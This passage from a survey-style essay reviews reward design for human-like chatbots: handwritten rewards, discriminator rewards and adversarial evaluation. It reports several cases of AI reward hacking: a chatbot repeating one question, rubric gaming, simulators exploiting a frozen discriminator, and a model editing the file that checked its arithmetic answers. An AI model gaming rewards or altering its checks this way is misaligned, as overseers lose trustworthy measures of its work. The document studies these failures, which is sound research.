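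Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, used question-asking as a separate reward, given when a reply contained a question word and a question mark. They trained one chatbot with REINFORCE applied word by word, and another with a method that also adjusted the network's representation of the whole reply. The first learned to ask a single question over and over. It earned more reward than the second, but its human ratings totaled 9.80 out of 28, the lowest of the ten chatbots in the study. The second chatbot's ratings totaled 14.14, the highest. People had longer chats, on average, with the repetitive chatbot than with any of the others.

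Saleh and colleagues also combined this reward with four others, for positive sentiment, low repetition, similarity to the user's message and low toxicity, which made it harder to exploit. With the combined reward, their own method scored 14.49, slightly above the 14.27 of the model they started from. Word-by-word REINFORCE scored 13.84, still slightly below the starting model.

### Dialogues corrupted with random replies

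Another approach is to take human conversations and replace real replies with random ones, which avoids having to list the properties of a good conversation. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used 17,877 conversations from Persona-Chat, in which crowdworkers get to know each other while playing assigned characters. A reply earned +1 if the person had actually given it, and −1 if it was picked at random from another conversation. For example, when a speaker mentions having just watched a horror movie, the real reply, that the other person would rather read, earns +1, and the random reply "i am good how about you" earns −1.

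The scores for whole dialogues came from a procedure in Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*. For a conversation with T replies, a program makes T + 1 versions, replacing anywhere from none to all of the replies, and gives each version

score = T − 2n

where n is the number of replies replaced. An eight-turn conversation scores 8 when intact, 0 when half its replies are random and −8 when all of them are. This produced 149,308 training dialogues without anyone having to rate them.

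The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the score from the text alone. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the true scores when it was given one or three sentences, but strongly with ten or more, and it did best with 25. Li's system, by comparison, based each reply on just the two preceding turns.

The chatbots in the 2019 experiment chose each reply from 20 candidates, one of which was the real reply. To keep the number of options manageable, the researchers sorted sentences into 100 clusters by meaning, and each chatbot learned the value of choosing from each cluster. They also sorted the conversations into 100 clusters by content and trained a separate chatbot on each. During testing, the system used whichever chatbot the score predictor estimated was doing best.

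The table shows the results on 999 conversations that the agents had not seen in training.

| Who chose the replies | Average reward | Real reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The people in the recordings | 7.78 | 100% |
| 100 agents | −2.89 | 32% |
| Maximum-likelihood model | −5.70 | 13% |
| One agent trained on everything | −6.48 | 8% |
| Random choice from other conversations | −7.06 | 5% |

The reward is a rescaled share of correct choices. With an average of 7.8 turns, choosing the real reply 32% of the time gives a reward of about 7.8 × (2 × 0.32 − 1), or −2.8. The 100 agents did much better than the single agent but still chose a stranger's reply about two-thirds of the time.

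Fifteen judges rated 500 dialogues for fluency, engagingness and consistency. The dialogues were made by giving 100 conversations to each of the five sources in the table. The predicted rewards correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91. This is high, and Cuayáhuitl and colleagues had pointed out in 2018 that nobody knew whether Li's three rewards agreed with human judgement at all. But the 500 dialogues included unaltered human conversations and ones full of random replies, and most measures of coherence could distinguish those extremes. Testing the correlation only on the dialogues in between would be harder. Every sentence was written by a person, so the ratings also couldn't show whether the reward would detect machine-written text.

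*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019) gave agents an easier choice, among three candidates, but their performance fell sharply on unseen conversations. They averaged 3.3 to 3.7 on conversations from the training set and −1.3 on new ones, where random choice scored about −2.6. This means they chose correctly roughly 74% of the time on the training set and 41% on new conversations, compared with 33% for guessing. Agents trained on all 17,877 conversations did worse than the average even on the training set, so more data didn't help them. One likely reason for the drop is that people seldom repeat themselves exactly. Only 720 sentences appeared in both the training and the test conversations.

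The drop is mostly a failure of the agents, since the score predictor worked well on new conversations. The reward is also flawed, because random replies are a poor model of how machines go wrong. A modern language model stays on topic, but its replies may be too polished or overly helpful, and shuffling human sentences won't produce examples of that. The scoring also treats the recorded reply as the only human one, although a random sentence will sometimes be something a person could well have said.

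### Why a list falls short, and why people still write them

Li and colleagues raised the main objection to their own method in 2016, writing that a reward defined by hand "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects" of an ideal conversation. In one of their simulations, the two copies of the system kept asking each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". Neither copy repeated its previous turn, so r₂ didn't catch the loop. A penalty for longer loops could catch it, but like each of the Loebner organisers' rule changes, it would stop only one tactic.

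Adding more items also doesn't stop a reward for questions or novelty from rising with every additional question or new remark, whereas being human-like often means doing something as often as people do. A designer can fix this for questions by rewarding a rate close to 28.8%. But a chatbot could then ask the same question in 28.8% of its turns, and the designer would need another rule about which questions to ask and when.

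Li and colleagues thought that rewards from real people would be better. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Li's dissertation, adds that these are costly and hard to scale, so the team's 2017 paper used a discriminator instead. Others have since tried to derive the list of traits from Turing-test transcripts rather than guess it in advance.

One advantage of written rewards is that people can inspect them. Saleh and colleagues could trace the repeated question to a rule that rewarded any question, however often the chatbot had asked it. Li's team could see that r₂ compared only consecutive turns. If a single learned score had risen in the same way, the researchers would have had to work out what was raising it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) makes the same case for rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language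 model or other evaluator scores one by one. Rubrics break a judgement into parts that people can read and audit.

This has brought handwritten lists of criteria back into use, including for human-likeness. *MUSE* (2026) describes a simulated user trained on a rubric covering human likeness (in tone, slang and sentence structure), consistency with a persona, and coherence with the conversation so far. *UserLM-R1* (2026) includes "oral naturalness" among its criteria. Such criteria are easier to read than Li's formulas but less exact, because "sounds natural" leaves most of the judgement to the scoring model, whereas anyone can recalculate r₂.

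A program can exploit a reward even when people can read it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Even when the scorer used in training was accurate, strong judges preferred the trained model if they used the rubric and the original model if they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. But because the criteria were explicit, the researchers could identify which ones had improved at the expense of the rest. They didn't test casual conversation, where it is probably even harder to write down everything that matters.

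## A discriminator used as the reward

A designer who can't list everything that makes a reply human can instead collect examples and train a classifier to tell human replies from machine-generated ones. In their 2017 paper on adversarial learning, Li and colleagues dropped their three formulas and used a discriminator's score as the reward. The score is the estimated probability that a person wrote the reply. It serves the same purpose as the judge's verdict in a Turing test, but a computer can produce it for every reply, and it is a graded number instead of a single vote.

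### The training loop

The system has two main neural networks. The generator takes the last two utterances of a conversation and produces a reply one word at a time. The discriminator takes the conversation together with a reply and outputs Q₊, the probability that the reply came from a person.

Both networks need a head start. Li's team first trained the generator by maximum likelihood on film subtitles, then used it to write the first machine examples for the discriminator. Half of these came from the team's 2015 reranking method and half from random sampling. After that, each round of training had two stages:

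1. The discriminator gets five updates. For each one, the program takes messages from the subtitles along with the human replies, has the generator answer the same messages, and trains the discriminator to label the two kinds of reply correctly.
2. The generator gets one update. It samples a reply, the discriminator scores it, and REINFORCE makes the reply more or less likely.

The generator's weights move in the direction

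(Q₊(x, y) − b) ∇ Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and y_t is its t-th word. This is Williams's rule again, with the log-probability of the reply written as a sum over its words. The baseline b comes from a third network, which looks only at the conversation and predicts the score the generator will get. Some messages are harder to answer convincingly than others, so a reply counts as good if it beats the usual score for that message.

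The discriminator is updated repeatedly to stop the generator from settling on whichever single reply scores highest, and in theory this works. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the discriminator is always the best possible one, maximising its probability of "human" minimises a standard measure of the distance between the human and machine distributions. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, once the discriminator has adapted, the machine that always gives A scores 0.33, one that picks at random scores 0.48, and a perfect mimic scores the maximum of 0.50. In practice, though, each generator update follows the discriminator as it was before adapting.

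### Credit for individual words

REINFORCE gives every word in a reply the same reward. In the paper's example, the message is "what's your name", the human reply is "I am John" and the generator's reply is "I don't know". A low score makes all three words less likely, even though the human reply also begins with "I". Ideally, "I" would get a neutral reward and the other two words negative ones.

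That requires a score for an unfinished reply, and Li's team tried two ways to get one. In the first, Monte Carlo search, the generator completes the unfinished reply five times at random. The discriminator scores each completion, and the average becomes the score for the words so far. Some completions of "I" will be good answers, but very few completions of "I don't" will. The scores below are invented, with a baseline of 0.5 throughout.

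| Words so far | Average score of the completions | Score minus baseline, word by word | Score minus baseline, one reward per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| I don't | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| I don't know | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The average estimates the value function for the unfinished reply, but computing it takes a lot of computation. A 20-word reply requires 100 completed replies, and a batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one GPU, so the team spread the work over eight.

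The second method trains the discriminator to score unfinished replies directly. The opening words of a reply appear in all of its longer fragments, which led the discriminator to overfit. AlphaGo's team had a similar problem with successive positions from one game, and Li's team borrowed their solution, using only one randomly chosen fragment of each reply. This method was much faster than Monte Carlo search but made the discriminator less accurate. Monte Carlo search gave better results when there was time to run it.

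Some of the printed samples show how the finer rewards can improve replies. In one, the question is how long the other person has had "this falling sickness". The system trained with one reward per reply answered that it didn't know. The system trained with Monte Carlo rewards answered, "A few months, I guess."

*End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents* (Ludwig, 2017) offers a different solution. Its discriminator judges each reply word by word, and it receives the generator's probabilities for every possible word instead of the one chosen. Since probabilities can change by tiny amounts, calculus can be used to work out how to adjust each one to raise the score, without REINFORCE. When 25 volunteers compared this system's replies with those of the same network trained only by maximum likelihood, the adversarial version got 69% of the 822 votes. However, the study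 covered just ten short dialogues, and both versions often produced nonsense, such as the adversarial version's reply "we are already on the world".

### Why training broke down

Training became unstable when the generator learned only from the discriminator's score. Within a few hours, the generator's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, rose sharply. This happened with and without word-level rewards, even though the generator had started out as a working model.

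Li and colleagues explain that training breaks down when a few unlucky updates make the generator worse. The discriminator then easily identifies the generator's replies as machine-generated and gives them all low scores. These scores indicate that the replies are bad but not what a good reply would be, so the generator can only find one by producing it at random. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word replies. Once all the scores are equally low, the updates carry almost no information.

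The solution was to train the generator on the human replies as well. The simplest version gives each human reply a reward of 1 and updates the generator as if it had produced that reply. With no baseline, the REINFORCE formula then reduces to the gradient of log p(human reply), which is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. So the final method alternates between training on the discriminator's reward and maximum-likelihood training on human replies. In a second version, the discriminator scores the human reply too, and the generator learns from it only if the score exceeds the baseline.

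The discriminator's score helps choose among replies that the generator already produces fairly often, but it can't supply those replies. In Li's system, the recorded human replies serve as the instructions that Turing wanted a teacher to give alongside rewards and punishments.

Image generators avoid part of this problem because a discriminator's score changes smoothly with the brightness of each pixel, so the generator can learn which way to adjust every pixel at once. Words can't be adjusted gradually like this. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes the resulting choice between REINFORCE, whose updates are right on average but very noisy, and smooth approximations, which are less noisy but biased. According to the same paper, most teams working on text started from a model trained by maximum likelihood.

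Goodfellow and colleagues' proof requires the best possible discriminator, but REINFORCE needs one that the generator can sometimes fool. Updating the discriminator five times for each generator update brings it closer to the best possible one but also makes it harder to fool, and a generator that falls behind depends on the human replies to recover.

### What the human judges preferred

Three crowdworkers judged each of 200 items, comparing the adversarial system with the 2015 reranking method. On single replies, the adversarial system won 62% of the time and lost 18%. In three-turn conversations between two copies of the same system, it won 72% and lost 10%.

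The handwritten rewards had done about as well as the discriminator against the reranking method in multi-turn comparisons, but hadn't significantly improved single replies. Li and colleagues conclude that the discriminator provides a more general reward than their formulas did. The results suggest this, although the two experiments used conversations of different lengths and didn't compare the two rewards directly.

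The crowdworkers judged which output was better, not which seemed human, and the comparison included no human replies. See and colleagues' chatbots had shown that people can like a system without finding it human. A separately trained classifier could still tell the adversarial system's replies from human ones about 90% of the time.

The same training method produced no clear improvement in preliminary experiments on machine translation. The researchers guess that adversarial training helps most when the model's outputs are distributed very differently from human ones, which is more likely when many outputs are acceptable. A message can have far more good replies than a sentence has good translations, so if they are right, conversation is one of the more favourable cases for this method.

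### Text GANs against plain likelihood training

Li's system was one of many GANs for text in the late 2010s. One motive for building them was to reduce "exposure bias". In maximum-likelihood training, a model predicts each word from the human words before it, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Adversarial training scores what the model writes, so it should teach the model to handle those mistakes.

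*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found that the evidence for these systems was weaker than it looked, because many of the papers measured the quality of individual sentences and ignored their variety. In one popular test, the training text came from an "oracle", a network with known probabilities, so researchers could calculate how probable each generated sentence was. Lower scores in the table mean more probable sentences.

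| System | Score on the oracle test |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, normal temperature | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At normal temperature, the likelihood model scored lowest. Lowering the temperature, which requires no training, put it ahead of every GAN. But the top-scoring model writes practically the same sentence every time, so the test was rewarding the wrong thing. When Caccia's team trained a likelihood model on news articles and set the temperature to zero, it produced identical sentences about a company's shares rising 1.5 percent.

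For a fairer comparison, the team ran each system at a range of temperatures and compared quality at equal levels of variety. The likelihood models beat the reinforcement-trained GANs at every level, on both the artificial text and the news articles. The team had built its own GAN from the best ideas in earlier papers and tuned it more heavily, trying 300 configurations compared with about 50 for the likelihood model.

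A generator's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, as one would expect if the generator was concentrating on the outputs that the current discriminator scored highest. The best GANs also had a lot of likelihood training beforehand and the smallest adversarial updates, so adversarial training worked best when it changed the model least. Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias did less damage than the difficulties of training a GAN on text.

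They tested freestanding sentences, not replies, so they didn't directly overturn Li's result. The reranking method in Li's comparison also chose from its model's most probable replies, so a lower temperature alone can't explain the crowdworkers' preference. But the crowdworkers compared two outputs at a time and couldn't have noticed if the adversarial system gave similar replies to everyone.

Results improved somewhat in 2020. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) traced much of the instability to how generators sample text during training. With more cautious sampling, their GANs compared favourably with likelihood training on free text generation, question writing and summarisation. They believed these were the first language GANs to do so.

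### Discriminators for large language models

Discriminator rewards returned in 2025 and 2026, this time to train large language models. These models already write fluently, so training no longer depends on the generator producing a good reply by chance. Several of the new projects use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

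The balance between the two networks still matters. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator that compared the small models' answers with GPT-5-Chat's. Before the adversarial stage, they trained both networks on GPT-5-Chat's answers. When they skipped this step for the discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter model ended up slightly worse than one trained by plain imitation. Doubling the size of the discriminator didn't help.

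With the preparation, adversarial training beat plain imitation. An automatic grader gave the 14-billion-parameter model 52.1 after adversarial training and 50.6 after imitation, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Human evaluators also preferred the adversarially trained models. But these models resembled GPT-5-Chat less in some respects. On the main test set, answers averaged 329 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-5-Chat, 319 for the imitation-trained model and 439 for the adversarially trained model. The imitation-trained model also shared more short phrases with GPT-5-Chat.

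In a toy experiment, Chi and colleagues found that imitation spread the student's outputs across everything the teacher did, while adversarial training concentrated them on the part the student could reproduce well. That concentration is sensible for a small assistant, but a program meant to talk as people do also has to cover the rest of the range.

### Frozen discriminators and the length of replies

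The new studies also tested freezing the discriminator so it stopped learning. When Chi's team did this, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, had the same problem with a model that plays the human user in conversations with an AI assistant. When the discriminator was frozen, the simulated user reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and ending the conversation in fewer turns. They then retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, taking half of the new training examples from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones. The earlier examples should make it harder for the simulated user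 to return to old ways of fooling the discriminator.

Retraining doesn't always stop a discriminator from relying on length. Damani's team rewarded a model for writing stories that a language model preferred to human ones and that a discriminator classified as human-written. When the discriminator was given the full stories, it relied heavily on their length even though it was continuously retrained, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. This resembles the cycling in Metz and colleagues' experiment. The general reason is that a reward that keeps changing makes training less stable, as noted in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, a 2025 study that applies the approach to musical accompaniment.

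Damani and colleagues made training more stable by giving the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the text. The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise compares responses only on features the developer chose. Limiting the input this way keeps the discriminator from relying on superficial cues, but it brings back a weakness of handwritten rewards, because the discriminator can't detect any difference that the description leaves out.

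### A discriminator alongside other rewards

Damani's team multiplied the discriminator's score by a correctness check, so a wrong answer received no reward however human it looked. In one experiment, a model learned to repair faulty computer programs. When trained on correctness alone, the model produced working programs but tended to rewrite them from scratch, whereas human programmers usually make small changes. With the combined reward, the share of successful repairs rose from 50% to 65%, and the changes stayed about as small as the human ones. With the discriminator alone, the changes were small but the success rate didn't improve, evidently because it was much easier to learn to make repairs that looked human than repairs that were correct.

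In another experiment, a model could cheat on arithmetic problems by editing the file that checked its answers. The discriminator compared its work with examples from another AI model, 10% of which also involved cheating. Cheating began to spread around step 30, then fell to a final rate of 1%, compared with more than 96% for models trained without a discriminator. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the work came from the model being trained. A handwritten rule could have banned this trick, but only if someone had anticipated it.

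### Whether the results are more human

The clearest evidence of a gain in human-likeness comes from Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, who trained simulated users for testing a mental-health chatbot. Their discriminator estimates, after each message from the user, the probability p that the user is real. The reward for a message is the change it causes in the log-odds:

r_t = log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) − log(p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1}))

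If a message lowers the probability from 60% to 30%, its reward is −1.25. The rewards over a session add up to the total change in the log-odds, so each message is credited with its part of that change. This solves Li's credit problem at the message level without random completions.

Zhu's team also avoided REINFORCE, partly because of the instability Li's team had reported. Instead, they took the two worst messages in each simulated session, had the simulator write eight alternatives to each, and trained it to prefer the best alternative to the worst. They kept only pairs in which the better message had a positive reward and the other a negative one. The simulator therefore always had a better message to learn from, which a low score alone doesn't provide. After each round, they trained a new discriminator.

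Team members who knew the simulators well then tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. They were right 67% of the time before adversarial training and 55% after three rounds, when guessing would give 50%. The simulated users' language also became more varied. The ratio of distinct word pairs to all word pairs in a session rose from 0.73 to 0.84, close to the 0.87 of real users. Here adversarial training restored variety that ordinary training had removed, the reverse of what Caccia's team had seen.

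Gul's results are less encouraging, and the tests were stricter. The team used three detectors: a new discriminator trained on the simulator being tested, a second trained on many simulators, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if it fooled any one of them. The first two columns of figures below show the average score for being human, in percent.

| Training | Discriminator trained on this simulator | Pangram | Passed |
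|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| Task rewards, no discriminator | 6.6 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Task rewards, frozen discriminator | 0.8 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
| Task rewards, retrained discriminator | 9.4 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Retrained discriminator, no reward for covering the task or ending on time | 2.7 | 78.8 | 81.2% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 85.1 | 100% |

The task rewards trained the simulator to mention everything the user wanted and then stop. They also made it sound less natural, but the retrained discriminator restored much of the lost naturalness. Using a frozen discriminator was worse than using none, as was using a prompted language model as the judge in either of the two versions tested. Gul and colleagues conclude that their method improved the simulator's performance on the task without sacrificing its naturalness, and the pass rates support this conclusion.

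In the first column, however, the finished simulator scored 9.4 and the version trained only by imitation scored 25.3, meaning that a discriminator trained on the finished simulator detected it more easily. The simulator in the fifth row, which had little to optimise besides the discriminator's reward, scored best on Pangram but only 2.7 with a discriminator trained on its own conversations. Even with regular retraining, the simulator had learned to satisfy the discriminators used during training, and a new one could still tell it from a person.

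## A discriminator used as the measuring instrument

A discriminator can also measure a finished dialogue system without training it. In adversarial evaluation, which needs no human ratings, researchers collect replies from people and from the system, train a classifier on some of them, and count how often it correctly identifies whether a person or the system wrote each of the rest. An accuracy near 50%, no better than guessing, counts in the system's favour.

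Statisticians use the same procedure to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. As *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains, the last step is to calculate how often guessing alone would produce such a high accuracy. With 400 test examples, guessing gives an accuracy between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so an accuracy of 62% would be strong evidence that the distributions differ.

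The accuracy also sets a minimum for the size of that difference. In the long run no classifier can beat the ideal judge's 1/2 + TV/2, so

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

If a classifier distinguishes human from machine replies with 62.5% accuracy, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.25. The distance could be far larger, since a better classifier might be right 99% of the time. An accuracy of 50% shows only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of every system. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a classifier with limited information may detect a poor model but "cannot certify that it is good".

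### Smart Reply

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried the method on Smart Reply, the feature of Google's Inbox by Gmail that suggested short answers to emails. An automatic judge was useful there because the emails were private. Engineers could see only combined statistics about sentences many users had written, so they couldn't ask people to rate the replies.

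"Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models" kept an email reply generator fixed and trained a second network to distinguish the generator's replies from human ones. It trained this network on held-out emails, half paired with the reply a person had written and half with a reply sampled from the generator. The second network classified 62.5% of the replies correctly.

To find out how the discriminator told human replies from generated ones, Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 replies to each of 100 donated emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score. The score depended heavily on length, and long replies scored well even when they were incoherent. Length does help identify generated replies, because generators of this kind tend to write replies that are too short. But a system could probably lower its detection rate by padding its replies.

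Among replies of equal length, the discriminator's ranking was almost uncorrelated with the generator's (average rank correlation −0.02). For an email asking "Are you going to Matt's party on Sunday?", the generator's top one-word reply was "Yes" and the discriminator's was "Ya". The generator seldom produces "Ya", so the word is good evidence of a human author, but it isn't a better answer than "Yes".

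Kannan and Vinyals acknowledged that they had no evidence that a system that fooled the discriminator would also do better with human evaluators. Their one reason for doubt was that discriminators have more trouble telling replies from human ones when the replies are sampled at random than when they are found by searching for the most probable wording, yet people usually find that some searching improves the replies.

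### Testing the evaluator

The 2017 paper by Li and colleagues took up a different problem, which is that a bad evaluator flatters every system. They called their measure adversarial success, or AdverSuc:

AdverSuc = 1 − the evaluator's accuracy

An evaluator that guesses will give any system the target score of 0.5, so the researchers tested their evaluators on four problems with known answers.

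| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Correct AdverSuc |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Random utterances strung together | 0 |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues in which the line after the reply replaces the reply | 0 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance between the evaluator's scores and the correct ones. It was 0.232 for a classifier that used only individual words, 0.193 for a neural network that processed the dialogue turn by turn, and 0.152 for a classifier that combined both kinds of information with language-model probabilities.

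These errors are larger than they look, because a coin toss would average only 0.25. It gets the first two problems right automatically and is off by 0.5 on the other two. The word-based classifier was therefore barely better than a coin toss. Li's team used the neural network for their main results, although it was less reliable than the combination. If the network was perfect on the first two problems, it mislabelled about 39% of the examples in the other two. Some of those errors are understandable, because the next line of a conversation is often still on topic.

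The table shows the main results. The last column comes from another check, called machine-vs-random accuracy.

| How the system produced its replies | AdverSuc | Machine-vs-random accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, searching for the most probable reply | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Maximum likelihood, most probable word each time | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| 2015 reranking method | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Variant that penalises generally common replies | 0.090 | 0.880 |
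| Maximum likelihood, words sampled at random | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial training, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, rewards for each word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

An ordinary model that samples its words at random scored highest on AdverSuc by a wide margin, but its replies were often incoherent. For example, it answered a message about doctors testing Sammy's response to conditioning with "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects".

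Machine-vs-random accuracy measures how often a classifier can tell a system's replies from human replies picked at random, which have nothing to do with the message. If accuracy is low, the system's replies may be little better than random ones. Replies generated by sampling scored only 0.679, while the best adversarially trained system scored 0.952.

A high score on this check isn't enough either. The systems that always chose the most probable words scored above 0.94, presumably because stock phrases are easy to tell from random lines of film dialogue. A system therefore has to do well on both this check, which detects random responses, and AdverSuc, which detects dull ones. The adversarially trained system did, but it beat the 2015 method by only 0.025 on AdverSuc, which is small compared with the evaluator's errors. It may also have benefited from the evaluator having a similar structure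 to the discriminator used in training.

The high score for random sampling was partly justified, because sampling restores some of the variety that a program loses by always giving its most probable reply. The sampled replies may therefore have been closer to human conversation as a group. But an ideal judge would immediately recognise a string of repeated "objects", so 0.372 was surely too high.

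### Human judges on the same task

Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, compared a discriminator with people. They took 900 short passages from telephone conversations, film scripts and film subtitles, and replaced the last line with a random one in half of them. The discriminator and 137 crowdworkers judged whether each last line was real, with three crowdworkers per passage.

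| Source | Discriminator, real or random line | People, real or random line | Discriminator, real or generated line | People, real or generated line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 58.3% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Film scripts | 67.7% | 67.7% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Film subtitles | 73.7% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 51.1% |

People were right only about two-thirds of the time, and they didn't agree much with one another. They tended to accept random lines as plausible, which is easy with only one or two lines of context. The discriminator did best on subtitles, which made up nearly all of its 3.3 million training passages. On telephone conversations, it classified almost everything as real, including 77% of the random lines.

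The last two columns come from a smaller test, in which a simple chatbot wrote the final line. People did no better than chance, and they mistook between 66% and 80% of the chatbot's lines for real ones. The discriminator did better, but only its 70% accuracy is clearly better than guessing, because with just 60 passages from each source, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by six or seven points. Bruni and Fernández had left out repeated replies, which removed one of the most common faults of chatbots at the time.

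A larger study suggests why classifiers can detect generated text that people miss. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) generated passages of about 192 tokens with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When they limited each word to GPT-2's 40 most probable choices, trained student raters identified the source 64% of the time and a classifier 88%. When they removed the limit, the students' accuracy rose to 71% and the classifier's fell to 79%.

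Restricting the choice of words prevents the odd phrases that people notice, but it makes common words appear too often. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of the restricted text, while in human text it took at least the 1,100 most common to reach that share. Readers don't notice this, but a classifier can easily detect it. This also explains the conflict Kannan and Vinyals described.

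Classifiers have kept this advantage with newer models. Zhu and colleagues tested their simulated mental-health users after two rounds of adversarial training. A discriminator trained on that simulator was right 54% of the time after one message, 67% after five and 76% after ten, while team members who compared whole sessions were right 56% of the time.

Classifiers may detect machine text better than people do, but that doesn't make them better judges of quality. *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019) ranked 12 generators of product reviews by how often they fooled 900 crowdworkers and by how often they fooled seven classifiers. The rankings didn't agree well. The crowdworkers' decisions agreed better with simple measures of word overlap than with the classifiers.

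Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, tested the connection with something close to the ideal judge. For each answer they calculated

log p_human − log p_machine

which is the ideal judge's log-odds that a person wrote it. They estimated the first probability with a language model that they had trained further on human answers, and the second with the original model. The score ranked the human answer above the machine's in essentially every test pair. But it was only weakly related to which answers people preferred, and among answers of similar length the relationship disappeared or reversed. This largely bears out Kannan and Vinyals's doubt, at least if "better" means what people prefer.

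### Training attackers against the detector

Li's four problems can reveal a weak evaluator but don't improve it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, tried to strengthen a discriminator by attacking it repeatedly. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write replies that the discriminator scored highly, until the discriminator's accuracy fell below a set threshold. They then trained the discriminator on those replies until its accuracy recovered, and repeated the cycle.

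This resembles a GAN, but here the discriminator is the end product, so the researchers made two changes. They kept the replies from every earlier attack in the training data, because a discriminator trained only on the latest attacker stopped detecting the previous ones. They also reset the generator to its original state before each attack, because early attackers succeeded with gibberish, and a generator that had learned to write gibberish was hard to return to fluent English.

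In round 5, the attacker's answer to "Why does anything exist?" began, "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". By round 40, it began, "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no." The later answer is still odd, but it is closer to something a person might post on Reddit, where the training conversations came from.

Attackers also tended to find one reply that worked after almost any message. To prevent this, Gao's team combined the discriminator's score with a second classifier's estimate of whether a reply belonged to the conversation or came from a random one. The combined score was the square root of their product, so an irrelevant reply scored badly even if it looked human.

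After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's accuracy was still above 75% against all the attackers up to that point. The researchers then tested it on other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-3, which it had not encountered in training.

| Source of the replies | Ordinary classifier | GAN-style training | Gao's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line copied from the conversation | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| DialoGPT, most probable words | 81% | 54% | 88% |
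| DialoGPT, sampled | 46% | 48% | 70% |
| The most successful attacker | 52% | 41% | 85% |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-3, sampled | 46% | 59% | 63% |

The ordinary classifier had trained on replies from DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, yet it did slightly worse than chance when DialoGPT sampled its words. Someone using that classifier would have concluded that DialoGPT passed as human. The hardened discriminator was right 70% of the time on the same kind of replies, so the earlier result was due more to the classifier's weakness than to the chatbot's quality.

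The same doubt applies to the 63% for GPT-3. Its sampled replies may have been close to what people write on Reddit, or a discriminator trained on GPT-3's replies might have caught most of them. Hardening a discriminator against one family of attackers doesn't show how far it still is from the ideal judge.

### What a low detection rate shows

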